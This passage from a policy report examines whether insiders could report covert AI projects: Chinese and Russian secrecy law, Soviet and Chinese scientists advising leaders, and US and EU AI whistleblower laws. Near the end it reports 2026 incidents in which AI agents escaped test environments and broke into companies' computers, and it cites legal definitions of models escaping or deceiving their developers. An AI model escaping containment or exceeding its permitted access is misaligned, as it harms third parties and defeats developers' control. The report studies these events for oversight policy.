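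- In March 2025 the ministry announced another death sentence, for a former research institute engineer surnamed Liu. People's Daily's *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* relates that he copied classified files out of resentment at missing promotions, and later offered them to a foreign spy agency to cover his trading losses.
- In May 2026 an account linked to the secrecy administration described an aerospace engineer surnamed Zhu, who got 15 years for photographing documents for a foreign spy organisation. He had earned 596,400 yuan, about $88,000, according to Global Times' *Chinese aerospace engineer sentenced to 15 years in prison for espionage*.
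- In November 2026 a publisher linked to the same administration reported a death sentence for an official surnamed Ma, whom foreign agents had recruited during a posting abroad. CBS News' *Chinese official sentenced to death for spying and leaking "top secret" information* puts his payments at more than 1 million yuan for 35 pieces of information.

All four accounts come from the authorities, who give only surnames and publish such cases as warnings. The accounts of Liu and Ma do not give sentencing dates. The cases are good evidence that courts use the heaviest penalties when classified material is involved. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to Lin, because Liu, Zhu and Ma sold secrets to spies, none of the four appears to have been reporting wrongdoing, and none of the accounts mentions AI. A court might be more lenient with an unpaid engineer who had told a treaty body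 about a single training run, but Article 111 would still apply, and her life could depend on how grave the judge considered the harm.

Russian law is similar, but more explicit about international organisations. Since 2012 its definition of treason has named them among the forbidden recipients of state secrets. Treason also covers financial, technical, advisory or other help to such organisations in activities against Russia's security. A 2022 amendment made it a crime, punishable by up to eight years in prison, to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or an international organisation in order to help such activities, even if the person has not handed over any secret. In 2023 Russia raised the maximum sentence for treason from 20 years to life. It has not carried out death sentences since the 1990s, so its worst penalty is lighter than China's. A defence lawyer could argue that exposing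 a treaty violation does not threaten Russia's security, but the authorities would be unlikely to agree.

### The reporting China encourages

China already has most of the parts of Rotblat's scheme. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, anyone who discovers espionage must report it promptly. State security offices must publish telephone numbers, mailboxes and online platforms for reports and keep informants' details confidential. The state also rewards informants, and Ministry of State Security rules issued in 2022 allow more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable tips.

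Chinese law protects state secrets in the same way. Article 47 of the State Secrets Law requires any citizen who finds that a secret has leaked, or may leak, to act at once and report it. Implementing rules that took effect in September 2024 reward people who do so promptly, according to China Daily's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). A colleague who sees Lin copying the logs therefore has a legal duty to turn her in and may receive money for it. Rotblat wanted enough potential informants around every covert project to make secrecy impossible, but here the law makes the whistleblower's own colleagues potential informants against her.

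China also has channels that are closer to ordinary whistleblowing. Citizens can report corrupt officials to the Communist Party's discipline inspectors by telephone or online, and unsafe workplaces to emergency-management offices, which pay rewards. The central government uses these channels to learn what local officials and companies are hiding from it. The channels show that Chinese citizens will inform on employers and officials when the state approves. They do not protect someone who reports the central government itself, and none of them sends reports to anyone outside the country.

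### Could a treaty change this?

The best argument that these laws are not decisive is that China could easily change them for a narrow purpose. Article 111 punishes people who *illegally* provide secrets. If a treaty required China to pass a law naming an AI agency as a lawful recipient, reporting to that agency would no longer be illegal, and Article 111 could stay the same. Chinese law already has partial openings for this. Article 36 of the Data Security Law provides for foreign requests for data to follow treaties that China has joined, and Article 4 of the State Secrets Law requires the disclosure of matters that other laws make public.

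An exemption could cover only the location, timing and approximate number of chips of an undeclared run, and leave out model designs and military uses. China would also have to suspend the trade secret, work secret and exit rules for the same reports, or officials could punish Lin under one of those instead. China already admits inspectors to its declared chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its secrecy rules do allow for a treaty it wants to keep.

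It is much more doubtful that an insider would trust the exemption. The secrecy administration would still decide what was secret, and it could find that a single sentence in a report went beyond the exemption. Probably no independent court would overrule it. An engineer would probably trust the exemption only after seeing somebody use it and stay free, and the first person to use it would have no such evidence.

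The second argument is that Beijing has reasons of its own to catch companies that cheat. Under an agreement, a private firm's secret project could bring sanctions on China for something its leaders had not ordered. The government also watches its AI companies closely, as the Manus affair shows. It might therefore welcome reports from people like Lin, and even set up a hotline for them. This seems right, and such reports would make a rogue company's project quite risky. But they would not stop the violations that Beijing itself orders, which are the main reason other governments want whistleblowers.

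The third argument is that American law would also punish many such reports. An American official with a security clearance who told a foreign inspector about a classified training run could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, and her motive would be no defence. The two countries differ more in how they treat people in Lin's position. An engineer working on an unclassified model at a private American company would mostly risk her job and a lawsuit. She could also go to Congress or a newspaper, and could take her family abroad without asking permission. Staff on the most advanced American AI projects would lose much of this advantage if Washington moved those projects into secret government programmes.

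## Can scientists in authoritarian states restrain their governments from within?

An insider who would risk prison by telling a foreign inspector about a hidden project can instead try to persuade the people in charge. Soviet scientists did this for thirty years. They probably helped bring about the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, and in 1986 they brought American seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. They succeeded mainly when the leader was already inclined to agree. Most of their arguments stayed secret for years, so other governments learned little from them about what the Soviet Union was doing.

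### Sakharov and the nuclear tests

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and did not doubt its importance. He first objected to the fallout. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear programme, asked him for an article attacking an American "clean" bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov calculated that one megaton of even a clean bomb would spread enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. He assumed that even the smallest dose does some harm, so the deaths rise in proportion to the size of the explosion.

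Sakharov described what followed in an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books. One of his memoranda prompted Kurchatov to travel to Yalta in 1958 and ask Nikita Khrushchev to stop that year's tests, without success. In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of atomic scientists that the Soviet Union would end a pause of almost three years and resume testing to support its policy on Berlin. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would undermine the test ban talks and set off a new round of the arms race. Khrushchev put the note in his pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he said that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave foreign policy to the specialists, and that he would be a slob "if I listened to the likes of Sakharov".

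Nobody else at the meeting objected openly. Sakharov still helped prepare the tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history that October. Its yield was about 50 megatons, which by his own figures would eventually cause some 330,000 deaths from radioactive carbon.

Sakharov tried again in 1962, this time to stop a single powerful test that he considered technically useless. He threatened to resign, and the minister in charge replied, "We're not holding you by the throat." Sakharov reached Khrushchev by telephone in Ashkhabad and begged him to intervene, but the ministry had moved the explosion to an earlier hour.

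The same year Sakharov had more success with a different kind of argument. The test-ban talks had stalled over how to check for underground explosions. A friend suggested to him that a treaty could ban only tests in the air, in space and under water, which caused the fallout and were easy to detect. The friend was probably Viktor Adamskii, a physicist at the same laboratory, since Adamskii has written about how he and his colleagues tried to persuade policy-makers to adopt this idea. Sakharov took the idea to the minister, and Khrushchev accepted it in July 1963. Three governments signed the treaty within weeks.

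It is hard to say how much the physicists contributed. The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with convincing the leadership, but he wrote only that it was "possible that my initiative was of help". Eisenhower had offered much the same deal years earlier, and ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an American oral history, notes that the Western powers had long favoured it. Khrushchev therefore had an offer he could accept at any time. The scientists most likely helped by making the deal respectable inside the Soviet government when he wanted an agreement.

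### Missile defence and exile

Sakharov stayed at the weapons laboratory partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in some future crisis. In 1967 he sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret memorandum advising it to accept a US proposal that both countries stop building defences against ballistic missiles. His widow, Elena Bonner, writes in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* (1999) that he argued the agreement would benefit both countries, though it might exempt small systems that could stop a few missiles from an outlaw state. The Central Committee refused his request for a public discussion.

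Sakharov then put the argument into a long essay on peace and intellectual freedom, which began circulating in typescript in the spring of 1968. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, asked the laboratory's scientific director to get Sakharov to withdraw it. Sakharov answered that it was too late, according to Time's *Sakharov*, an extract from his memoirs. A Soviet dissident had given a copy to a Dutch journalist, and the New York Times published the essay in July. That summer the minister barred Sakharov from returning to the laboratory.

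Moscow had agreed in June to negotiate on missile defence, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. Bonner concedes that no evidence has appeared that the essay influenced the decision. The timing also counts against any influence, because the essay was publicised abroad a month after Moscow agreed. The secret memorandum is more likely to have influenced the decision, but others in the Soviet Union and the West were making the same case.

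After 1968 Sakharov had an international audience but could no longer appeal directly to a minister. He turned to defending political prisoners and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. On 22 January 1980, after he had condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, police took him off the street and flew him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He had not been tried. *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (Sakharov, 1983) lists the restrictions placed on him there. He could not leave the city, meet foreigners, or write to or telephone anyone abroad, including his children, and he had to report to the police three times a month. He insisted that he had never revealed a state secret, and nobody has shown otherwise, so he was a dissenter rather than a leaker.

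### Velikhov and the American seismologists

Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up a committee of Soviet scientists to discuss arms control with American colleagues after President Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defences in 1983. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account by participants. Roald Sagdeev, the committee's deputy head, led studies advising the government not to copy Reagan's plan, since cheap countermeasures could defeat it. One of the heads of the Soviet missile industry opposed this advice and wanted to put interceptors in orbit too. Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power, and became a close adviser.

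In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials declined and suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions. That October Velikhov proposed to Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, that independent outsiders come and check.

The Natural Resources Defense Council raised $1 million for the work. Its seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the test site. Velikhov had obtained some government approval, but apparently not the Politburo's. In *Citizen Scientist*, Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) repeat his story that Gorbachev later raised the matter with the Politburo, met strong opposition and suggested dropping the project. Velikhov says he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story flatters Velikhov, who is its source, but it fits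 the haste of the operation.

Seismologists had also answered one of the main American objections, that the Soviet Union could hide a test behind an earthquake. An earthquake's signal is strongest at low frequencies. When Norwegian scientists filtered out the low frequencies from a 1979 recording, a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan stood out. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev this method in July 1986.

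The project changed opinion in the US Congress more than in the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest nuclear tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not pass a similar measure until 1992. Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987.

Gorbachev had let Sakharov return to Moscow, and in February 1987 Sakharov told an international forum that the Soviet Union should agree to deep missile cuts without waiting for Reagan to give up missile defence. Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles that December. Von Hippel (2017) argues in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* that the speech helped set the stage, but others had been giving Gorbachev the same advice in private. Gorbachev had also already read Sakharov's views, because the KGB bugged Sakharov's flat when two Americans visited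 three days before the speech, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, made the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. According to Abrams's review (2001), he argues that networks across the East–West divide shaped Soviet decisions on the test ban, missile defence and Gorbachev's reforms. The rival view is that American military spending forced the Soviet Union to give way. That view explains why Gorbachev wanted to save money, but not why he chose a test moratorium with foreign seismologists as a way of doing it. The scientists probably influenced the form of his policies more than their general direction.

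### Two doctors and a letter in China

China has no equivalent of Velikhov's 1980s committee, but it has several well-documented cases of experts challenging or advising the authorities.

Jiang Yanyong was a retired surgeon at the main military hospital in Beijing. On 3 April 2003 the health minister announced that the city had 12 cases of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, and three deaths. Jiang knew from colleagues that one military hospital alone had about 60 cases. He wrote to two Chinese-language television stations. Neither ran the story, but Time magazine published his figures on 8 April. The World Health Organization, which had a team in Beijing, got access to military hospitals a week later and said the city probably had far more cases than it had reported. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 cases and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

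The new leadership under Hu Jintao had its own reasons to act, since the epidemic was spreading and the cover-up was embarrassing it abroad. In 2004 Jiang, still an eminent army doctor, asked the leaders to reassess the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This time they did not want to hear him, and the authorities detained him for about seven weeks.

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group that seven patients from a local market had a disease like SARS. He was not trying to influence policy. Four days later, police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. He caught COVID-19 and died on 7 February 2020. After widespread public anger, a central government inquiry led the Wuhan police to withdraw the reprimand and apologise. By then the national government had acknowledged that the disease spread between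 people, so his vindication came too late to speed up the response.

Scientists' advice has worked best when it stayed private. In March 1986 four senior scientists, several of them veterans of China's weapons and space programmes, wrote to Deng Xiaoping urging the country to invest in advanced technology before it fell further behind. Deng's son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, passed the letter on, and Deng approved the proposal within days. This led to the 863 Programme, which funded computing, lasers, biotechnology and other fields for decades. But the scientists were asking the state to speed up, which is usually an easier request to grant than asking it to stop.

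### When leaders listened

Four conditions recur in the successful cases. The scientists had access to the leader, they offered something he already partly wanted, the state could not easily do without them, and they had foreign colleagues who brought ideas, equipment or publicity.

The second condition seems to matter most. In 1961 Sakharov had access and was about as indispensable as a scientist could be, but he failed because Khrushchev wanted the tests as a show of force. Two years later Khrushchev wanted an agreement, and a proposal from the same group of physicists succeeded. Status did give dissenters some protection. Sakharov kept a research post for more than eleven years after losing his clearance, whereas Li, an ordinary hospital doctor, was in trouble within four days.

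Concentrated power can help insiders. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) finds that after 1989 Soviet and Russian supporters of disarmament could campaign more freely but had less success in getting their policies adopted. In a centralised state, persuading one leader may be enough, but the policy then depends on that leader, and his successor may not agree.

These cases, like the known leaks and defections, are a biased sample, because appeals that a minister threw away unread would have left little trace.

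### Chinese AI scientists

Several leading Chinese AI scientists have warned publicly about catastrophic risk. The most prominent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In July 2025 he joined Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and others in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. They warned that AI systems might escape human control and called for red lines that countries could verify. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, signed an international appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

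Scientists also advise the government through official bodies. In 2019 the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy. In February 2025 a group of universities, laboratories and state research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. That April, Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher from Xi'an, lectured the Politburo, and Xi Jinping told the same session that AI brought unprecedented risks and required systems for early warning and emergency response. In September an official safety framework listed loss of human control among AI's risks.

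The scientists may have persuaded the leaders, but the sequence is equally consistent with officials choosing speakers who would support an existing policy. China wants international rules on AI in which it has a large say, and a scientist who calls for such rules is not contradicting the government. Neither the Shanghai statement nor the October appeal criticises a particular Chinese project, which is what an insider trying to stop a covert programme would have to do.

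Of the four conditions, these scientists appear to meet two or three. Top leaders listen to some of them, and the country needs their skills. The leadership says it wants AI to remain controllable, but it also wants to catch up with the United States, and a secret training run would bring these aims into conflict. The fourth condition is weakening because officials reportedly require top AI staff to get approval for travel, which makes it harder for them to keep up with foreign colleagues. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, raised a further doubt about applying the Soviet experience to China. Meetings with American scientists were rare during the Cold War, which made the participants special to their leaders, whereas Chinese and American scientists now meet often. He left open whether Chinese leaders could overrule their own security establishment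 on a scientist's advice.

### What outsiders can learn from scientists' contacts

Internal dissent can change what a state does without revealing its activities to outsiders. In *Sakharov and the Nuclear Test Ban*, an American scientist who helped shape US test-ban policy recalls that he and his colleagues "had no idea who Sakharov was" around 1960. They could not have known that the designer of the Soviet bomb was arguing against tests, or used his dissent to judge whether Moscow would keep a treaty. Even if an internal appeal stopped a covert project, a verifier would have nothing to confirm.

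Conversations between Soviet and Western scientists are only slightly better evidence. The Soviet Academy had to ask the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation to a 1960 meeting of Pugwash, the conferences of scientists from East and West that Rotblat helped to found. In a 1982 letter to Pugwash, Sakharov complained that the Soviet delegates were "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper. The letter did not reach the meeting he wrote it for.

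Contacts between scientists supplied evidence when they let foreigners take measurements or look at a site. The stations in Kazakhstan recorded earthquakes but no nuclear tests. In 1987 Velikhov took American congressmen and scientists to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the visitors could see that it was an early-warning radar whose wavelength was too long for directing a missile defence. But the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, and two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. In 1989 a similar group visited a laser site that a Pentagon publication had linked to a secret missile defence programme, and found only low-powered lasers.

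An invitation of this kind is informative because a cheating government would be less likely to issue it. Suppose that a government keeping its promise would invite foreign instruments with probability $a$, and one breaking it with probability $b$. After an invitation, the odds that the government is complying are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.04$ (both invented), even odds become ten to one. A cheating government loses almost nothing from a speech about the dangers of AI, so $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal for a speech and the odds hardly change.

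The calculation applies only to activity the visitors can observe. While Velikhov was showing Americans around nuclear and laser sites in 1989, Biopreparat was still secretly working on germ weapons. A similar arrangement for AI, such as Chinese and American researchers jointly testing monitoring equipment at a declared data centre, would have the same limit.

Scientists may learn more about hidden work from their colleagues' silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Rotblat's register of scientists would have been used to look for signs like this. Flerov could notice the silence because fission research had been open until then, and physicists in several countries had been racing to publish. Silence in AI research would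 be harder to interpret, because companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and a Chinese researcher who stops appearing at foreign conferences may only have failed to get permission to travel.

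## What can an employee of an AI company in a democracy report, and to whom?

An employee of an American AI company can report illegal conduct to government officials, and can usually sue if the company punishes her for it. Beyond that, a worker's rights in late 2026 depend on the state where she works, her job, and whether she is an employee or a contractor. The European Union protects more people, and sometimes protects those who go to the press. None of these laws lists international inspectors among the people she may report to.

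### The dispute of 2024

The current American laws grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They were also not supposed to mention the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's handling of advanced AI, had refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

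On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and the law did not yet cover many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, tolerate open criticism, and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

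Companies accepted part of this. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline and an assurance that staff may report to government agencies. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns in public. The main advantage of these promises is that they cover things that are not illegal. But the report goes to the company, which also decides whether it has kept its promise. An employee who disagrees has little recourse unless the promise is also in her contract or in law.

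*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the state's protections to the complaints from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for a federal bill.

### The laws in late 2026

The table lists the main laws and the federal bill. It includes the general whistleblower laws of California and New York, which are still important despite their age.

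| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report | Who may receive it | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious danger from a "catastrophic risk", or violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Court order, legal fees |
| California's general law | All employees | Any violation of law | Government agencies, managers | Lost pay, damages, civil penalty |
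| New York's general law | Employees and many contractors, including former ones | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, managers | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2028 | Employees of the largest AI developers | Safety concerns | Anonymous company channel, Attorney General's hotline | Penalties sought by the Attorney General |
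| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Violations of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channel, national authorities, EU AI Office; sometimes the public | Compensation; the employer must justify its action |

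SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most capable models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

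A covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, not proof. If the company fires her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who reported a monthly update on what they have done, and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

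*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises SB 53 for leaving out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and staff whose work does not directly concern safety incidents. It also points out that the law doesn't mention back pay or compensatory damages, and that it permits agreements to settle disputes by private arbitration. The coverage is narrow, but this is less serious because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place and makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. Any employee, including an accountant or a data-centre technician, can therefore report a breach of the framework under the general law and claim lost pay. However, the company writes the framework and can change it.

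New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and has no whistleblower section. An earlier version had one that covered contractors and subcontractors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes its removal as part of the changes made after the governor signed the law, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it to an earlier amendment. The removal matters less because New York's general law already covers many independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law, which is close to the protection sought in the 2024 letter. Under the general law, an employee normally has to raise the matter with the company before going to officials, with exceptions such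 as an imminent danger.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, an AI law with whistleblower provisions, on 6 July 2026. Those provisions probably take effect in January 2028, the date given in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* gives January 2027 for the law as a whole, but CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that lawmakers postponed the law by a year. They also barred private citizens from suing under it and left penalties of up to $3 million per violation to the Attorney General. An employee who lost her job would probably have to sue under the state's general whistleblower law.

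### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let a foreign government steal an advanced system. A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the employer to a federal jury if the department did not decide within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

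The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its health, education, labour and pensions committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support in June 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending on 5 November. Unanimous consent is fast, but a single senator can block it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills this way just before the election break.

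If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and appear eager to investigate technology companies. Half the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control need not hurt it.

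Congress could also weaken the existing protections before it adds new ones. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the most advanced models, would replace the California, New York and Illinois safety laws with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators have also discussed blocking some state AI laws, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026). If a federal law overrode SB 53 without including a whistleblower section, staff in California would still be covered by general whistleblower law, but they would lose the guaranteed anonymous channel and the right to report a danger that breaks no law.

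### Europe

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

The directive's protection extends to the staff of contractors and suppliers, and to colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for someone else's report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, but a worker can go straight to the authorities, who normally have three months to tell her what they have done. She can go public and keep her protection if they take no appropriate action in that time, or at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. None of the American laws in the table protects anyone for going to a newspaper.

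In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for reporting concerns about those models. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer the office's questions through an encrypted inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive did not cover the AI Act until eight months later, so anonymity was the main protection for the tool's first users.

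European law covers only some of the relevant employees. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the directive would hardly help her against a Californian employer. The AI Act also does not cover systems built solely for military or national security purposes, or most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a hidden training run could be legal under it.

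### How whistleblowers behave

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether these channels suit the people who need them. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American charity, and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where facts were unknown, they gave a range, with one end counting the unknown cases as "no" and the other counting them as "yes".

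| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| In the United States | 73% |

The moral motives are encouraging, because they suggest that people will report even when they gain nothing. But Beri and Baker sampled only people who had spoken up successfully and become well known, so their figure says little about how many troubled employees speak. Suppose that 100 insiders are morally troubled by a project and five of them report it, while 100 others are untroubled and one of them reports it out of spite. Five of the six whistleblowers, or 83%, then have a moral motive, although 95% of the troubled insiders stayed silent. (These numbers are invented.)

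Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias and think it explains much of the low figure for anonymity, since an anonymous source rarely becomes famous. They tried to compensate by recording what was known about colleagues who had kept quiet. The retaliation figure may be too high for a similar reason, because a dramatic firing helps get a case into the newspapers. The sample is also small, so even if the lists were representative, the true figure behind the 87% could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 95%.

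Their findings on the order of events are probably more reliable, since a study of whistleblowers that did not rely on famous cases found the same pattern. Half of the 30 first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least two thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This suggests that the internal channels California and Illinois require will receive many of the first reports, and that the quality of the outside recipient will matter most in serious cases. Beri and Baker recommend a specialised office to receive and investigate tips about AI and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, but the United States still has none.

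An office that receives reports also needs enough skilled staff to assess them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year, and critics say that a team of 30 to 50 people is far too small to sift them. An AI office would get fewer, but its staff would need to be able to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one.

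### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into several companies' computers during tests. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe three disclosures:

- Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got in. It did not yet know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own agent had escaped from a closed test environment.
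- Reuters later reported that the same agent had compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

A victim, a news agency and a developer made these three incidents public. Lau and colleagues don't credit a regulator or an insider with revealing any of them, though an employee may still have spoken to Reuters or complained in confidence. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, which may show whether any of them used SB 53's channel.

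The OpenAI case is a poor test of whether insiders will speak up, because they had so little time to do so. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery of its own role to 20 July, one day before the announcement. Employees who did not know what the agents had done could not have reported it, whatever their legal protection. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the faulty tests in the Anthropic case went back to April, so anyone there who had noticed the problem early would have had about three months to raise it.

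If a member of OpenAI's evaluation team had known about the attack from the first day and wanted to tell California's Attorney General, SB 53 would probably have covered her, because testing for dangerous behaviour is part of managing the risk of safety incidents. The attack would also have had to fit one of the law's two categories.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers an agent that escapes its developer's control and attacks another company, but only if there is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A break-in at one software platform does not clearly meet that threshold, but an employee could argue that a more capable agent might do the same to a hospital network or a bank.

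Alternatively, she could say that the company broke SB 53 by not reporting the attack to the state. But the law requires companies to report only "critical safety incidents", and most kinds involve death, injury or other serious harm. The one kind that requires no such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly say that it did not have to report the attack.

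The general law would give her more certain protection than the law written for this kind of event, even though it is older and does not mention AI. Breaking into another company's computers is normally a crime, and she would need only reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. It is unsettled whether anyone commits a crime when software does this without a person intending it, but she could report it without resolving that question.

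### What the channels leave out

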